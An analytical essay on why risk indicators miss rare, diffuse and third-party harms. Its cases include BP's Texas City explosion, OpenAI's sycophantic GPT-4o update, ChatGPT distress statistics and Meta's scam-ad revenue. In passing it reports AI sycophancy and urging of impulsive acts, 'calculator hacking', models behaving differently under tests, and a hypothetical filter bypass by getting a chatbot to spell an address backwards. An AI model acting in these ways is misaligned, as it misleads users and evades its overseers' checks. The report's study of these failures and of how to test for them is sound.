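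Evidence from British medicine suggests a smaller effect. In 2004 the National Health Service began paying general practices for their scores on more than 150 indicators, and these payments made up 20–25% of the practices' income. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) compared recorded quality with what earlier trends predicted. The typical rewarded indicator was 6.1 percentage points above its trend after one year but only 0.7 above after three. Among 19 indicators that never carried a payment, the typical one matched its trend after one year and was 1.9 points below it after three. The nine that covered simple tasks fell by 4.3 points, while the ten that covered treatments hardly moved.

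All 19 come from a single study, and some rewards had the opposite effect. For example, when doctors earned money for recording risk factors in one group of patients, they also recorded more of them in other groups. The review also shows that weakening incentives has a drawback. Three years after the health service withdrew payments for 31 indicators, scores on those indicators were typically 12.8 points below the expected level, although part of that drop may reflect poorer record-keeping rather than poorer care.

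Teachers in India did better still, contrary to the fear in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example. The trial randomly assigned 500 schools, with about 55,000 pupils, to bonuses, extra resources or neither, according to Marginal Revolution's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009). Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found that pupils in the bonus schools improved on conceptual questions as well as mechanical ones, and in subjects that earned no bonus. Pupils who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses scored 0.52 standard deviations higher in science and 0.3 higher in social studies, neither of which counted towards the bonus. Teaching the rewarded subjects probably helped pupils in the others, since a child who reads better can also learn more science.

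The closest evidence on companies with both a financial target and a safety problem comes from studies of workplace injuries. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found higher injury rates in US firms that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts than in firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The rates were 5% to 15% higher when firms were under the most pressure, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The higher rates coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which fits the model, but the evidence is correlational.

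Financial scrutiny may also help safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates in firms that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak. Managers at these firms are also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. The two findings are compatible, since a firm can have many analysts without being close to missing its forecast. Analysts can look up injury rates because US firms have to record injuries, but they have no similar record of the tests an engineer has stopped running.

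## Rare harms: an indicator that reads zero

Suppose the retailer adds an indicator for leaked addresses after all, counting the customers whose home address the chatbot has revealed to a stranger. It reads zero in the year when the engineer runs tests every Friday, and it will probably read zero again in the year after the tests stop, so the directors would see a green square in both years.

A harm is rare here if a company should expect well under one case in the period its report covers. This depends on both the harm and the company's exposure, meaning how many chances the harm has to occur. If triage software fatally misreads one patient in five million, a maker with 500,000 patients a year should expect one death in ten years. A maker with 50 million patients a year should expect ten deaths a year, so the harm is not rare for that company.

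Rarity makes a harm's likelihood hard to estimate, whatever the size of the loss. Some rare harms are also catastrophic, but that is a separate problem. One patient's death, for example, would not bankrupt the software's maker.

### What ten clean years rule out

The owner of the refund risk estimated its likelihood from two failures in five years. For a leak that has never happened, the same method gives a likelihood of zero and therefore an exposure of $0, however bad the leak would be.

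Suppose the true probability of a leak is 0.5% a year. If each year is independent, the chance of ten years without a leak is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%. Of 100 companies with this risk, about 95 would be able to report to their boards that they had no leaks in a decade.

A company can also reason backwards and ask which probabilities would make ten clean years surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance, so the limit is the yearly probability p that solves

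(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

After ten years without a leak, the company can rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly leak probabilities above about 26%. If a leak would cost $1 million, the expected loss could be $5,000 a year or $250,000, and the record is consistent with both. The record therefore can't show whether it is worth spending $15,000 a year on tests. This favours a sceptical manager over the engineer who wants the tests, because the person asking for the money has to supply the figure.

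The rule of three is a shortcut for longer records. After n trials without an event, the upper 95% limit on the probability is about 3/n. To derive this, replace 10 with n in the same equation and take logarithms, which gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or complications in their series of operations. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can rule out only a risk above 3%. Eypasch and colleagues restrict the rule to more than 30 trials. For ten clean years, it gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. Lowering the limit to 0.5% takes about 600 clean company-years (3/0.005). Sixty companies could reach that total by pooling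 ten years each, but only if they run much the same risk and report honestly.

Counting conversations instead of years gives a more impressive number but doesn't solve the problem. The retailer's chatbot answers 182,500 refund questions a year, so after one clean year the upper limit on the leak rate is about one in 61,000 questions. At that rate the retailer would still expect three leaks a year. Whatever the unit, a clean record excludes only rates that would have produced three or more events on average.

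Entering the upper limit in the register overstates the total when a company adds risks together. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. A company with 20 rare risks and no disasters in ten years would enter 26% for each, and so expect about five disasters a year.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and to use everything one knows. In this Bayesian approach, an analyst starts with an estimate based on outside knowledge, called a prior, and updates it with the company's record. If experience elsewhere suggests a risk of 0.5% a year, and the analyst gives that as much weight as 200 company-years, ten years without the harm lower the estimate only to 0.48%, because almost all of the information comes from outside the company. An analyst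 without outside knowledge could use a "neutral" prior, but two common ones give estimates of 8.3% and 4.5% for the same ten years.

### The injury rate at Texas City

BP's refinery at Texas City, Texas, had plenty of safety data, but managers paid most attention to a figure that had little to do with explosions. On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires there killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the accident in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). At the CSB's urging, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker.

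That morning, workers restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into it without draining any. Shortly after 1 p.m. the liquid stood 158 feet high in the 170-foot tower, while the control screen showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened for six minutes, and liquid shot out of a 1950s stack that had no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. All the dead were contractors working in and around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the base of the stack.

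In the preceding years, BP had rewarded low costs and few personal injuries. Cost made up 50% of the refinery's bonus formula and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004, the formula's only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which excludes deaths. In July 2004, the site reported its "best ever" injury rate to the visiting head of BP's refining and marketing business. A ruptured pipe had caused a $30 million fire there in March, and a contractor had fallen to his death in May. In September, hot water and steam killed two more workers.

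Other figures were getting worse. The refinery recorded 399 leaks and spills from its equipment in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. In 2002, its staff closed 95% of the process-safety items raised by audits and accident investigations. In 2004 they closed only 79%, against a target of 90%. The manager in charge said that the rate had fallen since BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict such a fall, though the link to bonuses is one manager's explanation.

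People at the refinery knew about the danger. In August 2004 the process safety manager warned plant managers that major accidents were easy to ignore because they were rare. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts. The site's business plan of 15 March 2005 warned that someone would probably die at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

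Budget cuts also contributed to the accident. BP had cut the refinery's budget by 25% in 1999 and ordered another 25% cut for 2005, part of which it later restored. But a BP vice-president for health and safety told the CSB that executives had considered stepping in further at Texas City and had not done so because injury rates had improved. Financial losses from the accident exceeded $1.5 billion, so costs falling on others do not explain why BP overlooked the hazard.

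### Slips, falls and explosions

Personal accidents, such as slips, falls and car crashes, usually hurt one worker at a time. A company can reduce them with protective gear, seat belts and training workers to be careful. Process accidents, such as fires and explosions, come from corroded pipes, failed alarms and poor design, so preventing them takes inspection, maintenance and engineering. A refinery can therefore reduce personal accidents while its risk of a fire or explosion rises. In 2004, staff at BP's Texas City refinery recorded 48,000 observations of how colleagues worked, but the programme seldom examined the safety systems.

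Rarity also keeps explosions out of the injury rate. In a normal year there are none, so the rate reflects only how well a company manages minor hazards. It can be perfectly accurate and still be useless as a guide to major ones. (At Texas City it may have been inaccurate as well, because the refinery's own plan said that staff were not reporting all incidents for fear of the consequences.)

BP had been told this before, in a British government report on three accidents in 2000 at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland. The Baker panel found that BP was not unusual in relying on injury rates, and noted that US rules required companies to record only injuries. The federal workplace regulator also focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

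### Near misses and leading indicators

A defender of metrics can reply that BP chose the wrong ones. Texas City supports this view, because there were many warning signs that could have been counted before the explosion. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, liquid had risen above the range of the gauge, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. Nobody reported these deviations. The stack had been involved in eight earlier incidents, and BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

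Safety engineers use lagging indicators, such as the number of leaks and near misses, to count failures that have already happened. They use leading indicators, such as the share of inspections done on time, to check whether safeguards are in place.

Near misses are useful because a rare harm often requires that something fails and that the failure is not caught. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability that an AI system fails from the probability that the failure causes harm, and suggests near-miss logs as one way to measure the probability of failure.

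Suppose the retailer adds a filter that blocks any reply containing a customer's address, and it blocks 20 replies in a year. Engineers then plant addresses in 3,000 test replies, and the filter catches them all. By the rule of three, it probably misses no more than one in 1,000. The retailer should then expect at most about 0.02 leaks a year, or one in 50 years. That is far below the 26% yearly limit it could get from a decade without leaks. The calculation assumes that the planted addresses resemble real leaks, but a stalker might get an address past the filter by persuading the chatbot to spell it backwards.

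A near-miss count is a poor target, however, because staff can lower it by reporting less. Aviation deals with this through confidential reporting systems. Whether staff report also depends on whether anyone acts on their reports. At the end of 2004, Texas City had completed only a third of the fixes its process-safety investigations had recommended.

Process-safety indicators spread after 2005, as the CSB recounts in *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. An institute of chemical engineers published a book of leading and lagging metrics in 2007, and an industry standard followed in 2010. The standard sorts indicators into four tiers, and companies can report the upper two publicly and use the lower two inside each plant. Its third edition, from 2021, requires companies to weight events by severity. BP now tracks indicators including fires, leaks and overdue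 inspections.

There is much less evidence that such indicators predict accidents. The CSB counts the standard as an improvement but does not compare accident rates before and after it. The Baker panel recommends leading indicators but admits they are "not absolutely predictive", since equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date.

BP's own figures are mixed. Leaks at Texas City rose by 52% in the two years before the explosion, but overdue inspections fell from 2,105 to 1,788, although figures for some equipment are missing for 2002. A manager who watched only the inspections would have felt reassured. BP's Toledo refinery had 99 leaks in 2005 but no explosion on that scale. Each of BP's three other US refineries outside Texas City had less than a fifth as many leaks. There are too few major accidents for researchers to test an indicator properly. The case for counting leaks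 rather than injuries such as sprained ankles rests mainly on engineering, since a leak can lead to an explosion.

### AI incidents as a base rate

Public incident databases are the nearest AI equivalent to the industry loss registries that Beasley and colleagues suggest. Aviation's safety record inspired one of the best known, the AI Incident Database, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). But the database relies mostly on news reports, and journalists rarely hear about failures that engineers catch in time. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* notes that near-miss logging is also less standardised in healthcare AI and content moderation than in aviation.

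In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a count of incidents depends on how often people report harm and how widely they use AI, as well as the rate at which use causes harm. They searched the database for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They counted two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from three entries that each summarised many cases, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

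The bias can also run the other way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, says that public attention inflates the number of reports, but individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. An insurer could then see fewer reports while the harm stayed the same.

Mandatory reporting has done little to fill the gap so far. As of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had laws requiring reports of AI incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and New York's takes effect in 2027. The two state laws cover a handful of leading developers and do not require public disclosure. The EU covers more companies, but no one is required to combine or publish the reports. A company therefore cannot look up how often products like its own cause harm.

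Even complete records would have a further weakness, because the rule of three assumes that the probability of harm stays the same from one trial to the next. A refinery may run the same stack for fifty years, while a company may replace its AI model within months. If the retailer switches models in July, or keeps the model but lets it issue refunds directly, the clean record from January to June comes from a different system. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) concludes that past incidents are an insufficient guide to future harm for this reason, and that many AI risks have no base rate because they have not yet materialised.

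Past rates can still be useful. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways. On average, their method was no better than assuming the same rates as for the previous model, because many rates had barely moved. Where a rate had changed by at least half, their forecast was closer in 8 of 11 cases. The old rate is a good forecast when little has changed, but a company may not know in advance whether that is the case.

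### Testing before release

Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. Automated graders then looked for misbehaviour. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI later measured. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a kind of misbehaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times higher. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

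Simulation can also miss very rare misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations, so a service with 100 million conversations a day could have almost 3,000 cases daily below it. The hypothetical triage error, at one patient in five million, is 150 times rarer than the threshold. They therefore still want stress tests, which put a model in difficult situations on purpose, although a model may recognise such a test and behave differently. In the simulations, models suspected a test about as rarely as they did in ordinary use.

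Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test query will draw out a harmful answer, even if that probability is tiny. The highest probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows, so they can forecast it for a set up to 1,000 times larger than the one they tested. Like a near-miss log, this method gets information from tests in which nothing went wrong. The forecast will mislead a company if its users later ask kinds of questions that the test left out.

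These methods narrow the range for some rare harms, but they cannot yet fill in the likelihood column of a risk register. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference on AI safety, calls quantitative risk assessment for AI an important open research area. Where data are missing, researchers ask experts. Saeri and colleagues draw on a survey in which 272 specialists estimated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks over three rounds. A company could put such an estimate in its register. But a board that has followed Gartner's advice to replace likelihood estimates with observable results would have to reject it, and would be left with an incident count of zero.

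## Diffuse harms: losses too small to be recorded one by one

An incident count can also stay at zero while a diffuse harm happens every day, because each loss is too small or too hard to trace for anyone to report. Some diffuse harms affect many people at once, like a tiny overcharge on every sale. Others build up over a long time, as when someone gradually comes to rely on a chatbot in place of friends and no single conversation causes the harm. A harm can also be both widespread and gradual, as it would be if chatbots shifted the political opinions of millions of voters over many years.

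### A $200 million loss without a complaint

Suppose an AI shopping assistant has 100 million users. It tends to recommend slightly more expensive products than users need, which costs each of them $2 a year. Users complain only about losses of $50 or more, and the company's KPI for customer harm is the number of complaints. The KPI is therefore zero, even though users together lose $200 million a year.

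Now suppose a billing error overcharges 1,000 users by $200 each. The total is $200,000, a thousandth of the other loss, but the error could lead to 1,000 complaints. A manager who ranks problems by complaints would fix the billing error and never hear about the recommendations.

The sharp $50 threshold is a simplification, but a more realistic one would change little. At the invented retailer, only one in ten customers complained about losing $60. Letting the losses vary also makes little difference. If they follow an exponential distribution with the same $2 average, so that most are small and a few are larger, the chance that a given user loses more than $50 in a year is e⁻²⁵, or about one in 72 billion. A loyal user does lose $50, but the loss is spread over 25 years.

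A user who did want to complain would also struggle to show that the assistant was to blame. Household spending moves by hundreds of dollars from year to year, because of a new baby or a broken washing machine, and nobody can pick out $2 among those changes. The company could do so with an experiment. It would switch off the bias for a random group of users and compare their spending with that of a second group. If annual spending has a standard deviation of $500 across users, the standard error of the difference between two groups of n users each is

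500 × √(2/n)

With 10,000 users in each group, the standard error is about $7, and a $2 loss is too small to distinguish from random variation. With a million in each, the standard error falls to $0.71, and the experiment would detect the loss about four times in five. A company of this size could run this test but has little commercial reason to. If it earns a commission on each sale, the bias already appears in its figures as higher revenue.

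An average can also hide a small group with large losses. The average would still be $2 if 99.9% of users lost $1 each and the other 0.1%, or 100,000 people, lost $1,000 each. Those people are perhaps compulsive shoppers who buy whatever the assistant suggests. Their losses are far above the threshold for complaining, but they may not complain because they blame themselves for the debt.

### The update that users liked

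In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. The company explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write replies that score well on several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour replies that agree with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested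 it separately.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are prepared tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. The results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while others kept the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it, based on their ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used it.

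The warning came from experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy, a risk that OpenAI had discussed for some time but that no test in its release process tracked. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process.

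OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, citing positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

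User approval was a poor test for this harm because users liked part of what was harmful. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may give a thumbs-up to an enthusiastic yes and regret quitting a month later, but the feedback data will include only the thumbs-up. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Neither account estimates how many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users the update harmed, or how badly. The case is therefore evidence of a gap in the tests, but it is little help in estimating the size of the loss. The harm was also easier to notice than most diffuse harms because the model changed abruptly. If OpenAI had introduced the same change in ten small steps, the expert testers would have had much less to object to at each step.

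Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was indirect measures or staff impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, give long-term satisfaction more weight, and add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. In a simple sycophancy evaluation, testers ask a model each question twice, once neutrally and once after stating a wrong opinion, and count how often the answer moves towards the opinion. A manager can put the resulting percentage on a dashboard, but the test covers single replies and would miss an effect that takes months to build up.

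### How a fraction of a percent becomes a million people

Six months later, OpenAI estimated how common some of the slower harms are. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the percentages of users who show signs of serious distress or of unusual attachment to the chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these percentages into numbers of people by assuming about 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* did the same for two of OpenAI's three groups.

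| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The groups overlap, so the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million people a week. The figures are even smaller as a share of messages. For example, 0.03% of messages suggest heightened attachment.

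A group this small hardly affects an average. Suppose an update raises satisfaction by one point on a 100-point scale for 99.85% of users and lowers it by 50 points for the other 0.15%. The average still rises by 0.92 points. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include only about 15 people from the second group. The company would have to know who they were to notice that their satisfaction had dropped.

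To find such people, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad replies, and had outside clinicians review its definitions. It then used the guides to train the model and track its replies. The company estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in ordinary use by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. In a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, automated graders judged 97% of the new model's replies acceptable, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. Unlike the testers who had felt a vague unease in April, a team working on the problem now had a figure to improve and could report its progress to management.

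The percentages in the table count people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many of them would have had the same thoughts without a chatbot, and some may have got useful help from it. Estimating the harm would also require knowing the share of bad replies and how much worse off those replies left people. OpenAI made the conversations and replies countable, but its figures still leave out the effect on users' lives.

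### Two lists of national risks

The UK government has also had trouble scoring slow harms, and it now lists them separately. Its *National Risk Register* (2025) covers 89 acute risks, which are distinct events that call for an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Officials score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact, much as a company does on a five-by-five grid. A risk scores 5 for impact, for example, if it would cause more than 1,000 deaths. Likelihood is the chance that a plausible worst case will happen at least once in the next five years, or two for malicious acts.

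The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a companion document from July 2025, covers 26 long-term problems that gradually weaken the country's economy, communities or security. They include climate change, disinformation and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The government last included chronic risks in the main register in 2020. It says it separated them because emergency planners find the register easier to use without them. Chronic risks mostly call for policy changes rather than the ambulances and evacuations that acute risks may need.

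The other reason is that, according to the UK Government, traditional assessments based on probability are less effective for chronic risks because these risks are "systemic and enduring". Biodiversity loss, for example, is already happening, so the chance that it will happen at least once in the next five years is 100%, and that figure doesn't show how fast it is getting worse. Air pollution appears in both documents, as an episode of poor air quality in the register and as year-round pollution in the companion analysis.

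For the chronic list, officials reviewed the research, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks make each other worse. The chapter on AI covers biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud, disinformation and the growing power of a few technology companies, but has no score for likelihood or impact. It also links AI to acute risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and the 2025 register describes AI's effects as both chronic and acute.

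In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department kept its own AI risk register, which includes such scenarios. The government has since taken two steps that deal with sudden events, but neither would detect a loss that is small for each person and spread across millions. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new entries, including cyber attacks on water and police systems, and pointed to the rapid spread of AI. In October, its *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised to prepare for serious incidents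 involving AI agents and to look at how to report near misses.

A separate list records slow harms without scoring them on a scale that does not suit them. But an official who has to divide one budget between flood defences and biased hiring software then has a score for the flood risk and a few pages of description for the hiring software.

The analysis also offers businesses an exercise in which staff choose several chronic risks, write a scenario that combines them and project its consequences up to 20 years ahead. The stated aim is to test how the risks "would affect your organisation". A social media company could complete the exercise and learn how disinformation might affect its advertising sales without asking how much its own product adds to the problem.

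### When the evidence is weak

A manager could object that companies are right to leave out many diffuse harms because nobody has shown that they exist. Multiplying a guessed loss per user by 100 million users produces an alarming total even if the guess is wrong. If the shopping company runs its experiment with only 10,000 users in each group and finds a $2 loss, the 95% margin of error is about $14 either way. Each user might be losing $16 a year or gaining $12, so the total could be anything from a loss of $1.6 billion to a gain of $1.2 billion, and the manager would be right not to act on that result alone.

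Real measurements have similar problems. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that its detection system must accept some false alarms to find enough real cases. Suppose 0.1% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and a system finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags seven in every 10,000 other users. It would flag 0.15% of all users, and nearly half of those flags would be mistakes. Judging the replies is also difficult, since the clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. Still, the true number in this example would be 800,000 people a week, which is enough to justify examining the replies they get.

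Nobody has looked properly for many diffuse harms, so the objection is weaker than it would be if someone had looked and found nothing. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for judging AI systems against ethical principles. Most assessed the model or its output, and only a quarter assessed how users interact with it. Only a few papers, on energy use and carbon emissions, discussed how their measures could support long-term monitoring. Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one part of a system, such as the model, to a harm that users later experienced. They classed 205 of the measures under harms to society at large, but all of these dealt with the environment or with how well people understand AI systems, and none covered cultural, economic or political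 damage.

Their main search ended in August 2023, so newer work on chatbots may have filled some of these gaps. Because the link between measurements and harm is missing, scores on ethics measures are weak evidence of either safety or harm.

Companies cannot test for every small harm someone can imagine, so they need a way to choose. The April update to GPT-4o met two sensible conditions for a closer look, because OpenAI already knew sycophancy was a risk and some of its expert testers had noticed something wrong. A company that counts diffuse losses should also count diffuse gains. If the shopping assistant saves each user an hour of searching a year, the company could fairly say that most people would consider that worth losing $2. But it would still have to find out whether $2 is only an average, with 100,000 people losing $1,000 each. Outside researchers cannot easily check this, because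 only the company can switch off the biased recommendations for some users and see what they spend.

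## Third-party harms: losses that fall outside the company

Suppose the shopping company runs its larger experiment and learns that the assistant costs users $200 million a year. It still has to decide whose losses belong in the impact column of its risk register. If only its own losses count, the entry is what the harm to users might cost the company in refunds, fines and lost customers, which may be close to nothing.

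Users of the assistant can switch to another one, but the pensioner whom a fraudster deceives with a cloned voice is not a customer and has no business to take elsewhere. Economists call this kind of loss a negative externality, a harm that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it.

The internalised share, s, is the fraction of a harm that comes back to the company as a cost. If other people lose H, the company records a loss of s × H. Suppose fraudsters use the hypothetical voice-cloning product to take $50 million from pensioners in a year. A few victims sue and settle for $800,000, a regulator fines the company $700,000, and the company loses $500,000 in profit from business customers who leave after the bad press. Its losses total $2 million, so s is 4% and the register shows a correctly calculated impact of $2 million.

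Suppose the company could check that each speaker had agreed to the cloning. The checks would cost $5 million a year and stop 60% of the fraud. Pensioners would keep $30 million, but the company would save only $1.2 million, so it would reject the checks. It would accept them only if s were at least 5/30, or about 17%.

A low s also changes how risks rank. A billing fault that costs customers $5 million, of which the company would have to refund 80%, has an impact of $4 million. It ranks above the fraud, although it causes a tenth as much total harm.

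The company can also shrink the entry without reducing the harm. For $300,000 in legal work, it could tighten its terms of use and win more of the lawsuits. If that halves s, the impact falls by $1 million and the money looks well spent, but pensioners still lose $50 million.

The share s can be negative or exceed 100%. The invented retailer kept the $54,000 that its 900 silent customers lost, so s was negative for them. A fine larger than the damage would push s above 100%.

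### How outsiders enter a cyber-risk model

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method for expressing cyber risks in money, makes this logic explicit. The security executive Jack Jones devised it, and The Open Group, a standards body, publishes it. An analyst estimates, usually as ranges, how often a loss will happen and what it will cost each time, and a simulation combines these estimates into a spread of possible annual losses.

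FAIR divides an event's cost to the organisation into primary and secondary loss. Primary loss is the direct cost, such as staff time spent investigating a leak. Secondary loss arises when outsiders react, for example when customers leave, victims sue or a regulator imposes a fine. The analyst estimates how likely outsiders are to react and what their reaction would cost the organisation.

Suppose the retailer's chatbot leaks 1,000 home addresses. The investigation costs $40,000. The analyst puts the chance of a reaction at 30% and its cost at $500,000, so the expected loss from each leak is

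$40,000 + 0.3 × $500,000 = $190,000

One of the customers spends $8,000 moving house to escape a stalker. That $8,000 becomes part of the company's loss if the customer sues and wins, but not if the customer moves without suing. The estimated loss therefore rises when customers become more willing to sue, but stays the same if each customer suffers twice as much and reacts no more strongly.

Counting only the company's own losses is right for some purposes, such as deciding how much insurance to buy, where including other people's losses would give the wrong answer. An analyst could use the same model to estimate customers' losses, but someone would have to request and pay for that second analysis.

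### Financial and double materiality

Accountants and securities lawyers face the same boundary when deciding what a company must report. Under financial materiality, a company reports matters that are important to investors. The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Double materiality adds a second test, based on the company's effects on people and the environment. A matter that passes either test must be reported, even if it will never cost the company anything.

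The voice-cloning fraud could fail a test based on effects on investors but pass one based on effects on people. A $2 million loss matters little to investors in a company that earns $500 million a year, but the loss of $50 million by pensioners, most of whom will never recover it, is a serious harm.

The European Union (EU) made double materiality a legal duty in its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022. Under the directive's standards, a company judges the severity of a harm by how grave it is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to put right. The company also considers likelihood if the harm has not yet happened, but severity takes precedence when human rights are at stake. A risk register that multiplies severity by likelihood lacks this rule, so a very grave harm can score low because it is unlikely.

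The EU has since exempted most of the roughly 50,000 companies it originally meant to cover. In 2025 lawmakers postponed reporting by two years for companies that had not yet started, and in early 2026 they limited the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. EFRAG, which drafts the standards, proposed cutting the mandatory data points by 61%. The rules still require double materiality, but the thresholds depend on a company's size rather than the harm it causes, so a voice-cloning start-up with 200 staff would be exempt no matter how many pensioners lost money.

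### Scam advertising at Meta

Companies seldom publish their estimates of what harm to other people will cost them. Some of Meta's became public in November 2025, when the reporter Jeff Horwitz began describing a cache of the company's internal documents. The articles, collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, concern fraudsters who advertise fake investments and shops on Facebook and Instagram, sometimes with AI-generated celebrities. Meta's paying customers are the advertisers, including these fraudsters, while most of the victims are users, who pay Meta nothing.

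In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Staff estimated that users saw 15 billion ads a day that showed clear signs of fraud, and that these ads alone brought in about $7 billion a year. In May 2025, safety staff estimated that Meta's platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

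Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads. In a November 2024 document, its staff compared the cost of a settlement with the revenue from these ads. Every six months, Meta earned $3.5 billion from the scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. This almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to the same document, Meta's leadership decided to act only when regulators were about to force it, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more strictly. The retailer reasoned the same way when it compared the price of weekly checks with the refunds they would save. Meta's comparison, as Reuters describes it, does not include the victims' losses.

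Meta also capped the revenue it would give up to prevent harm, whereas a risk tolerance normally caps the harm a company will accept. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Legitimate ads that the team blocked by mistake counted towards the limit. If the team had used the whole allowance on the ads with higher legal risk, it could have removed less than 4% of them, measured by revenue.

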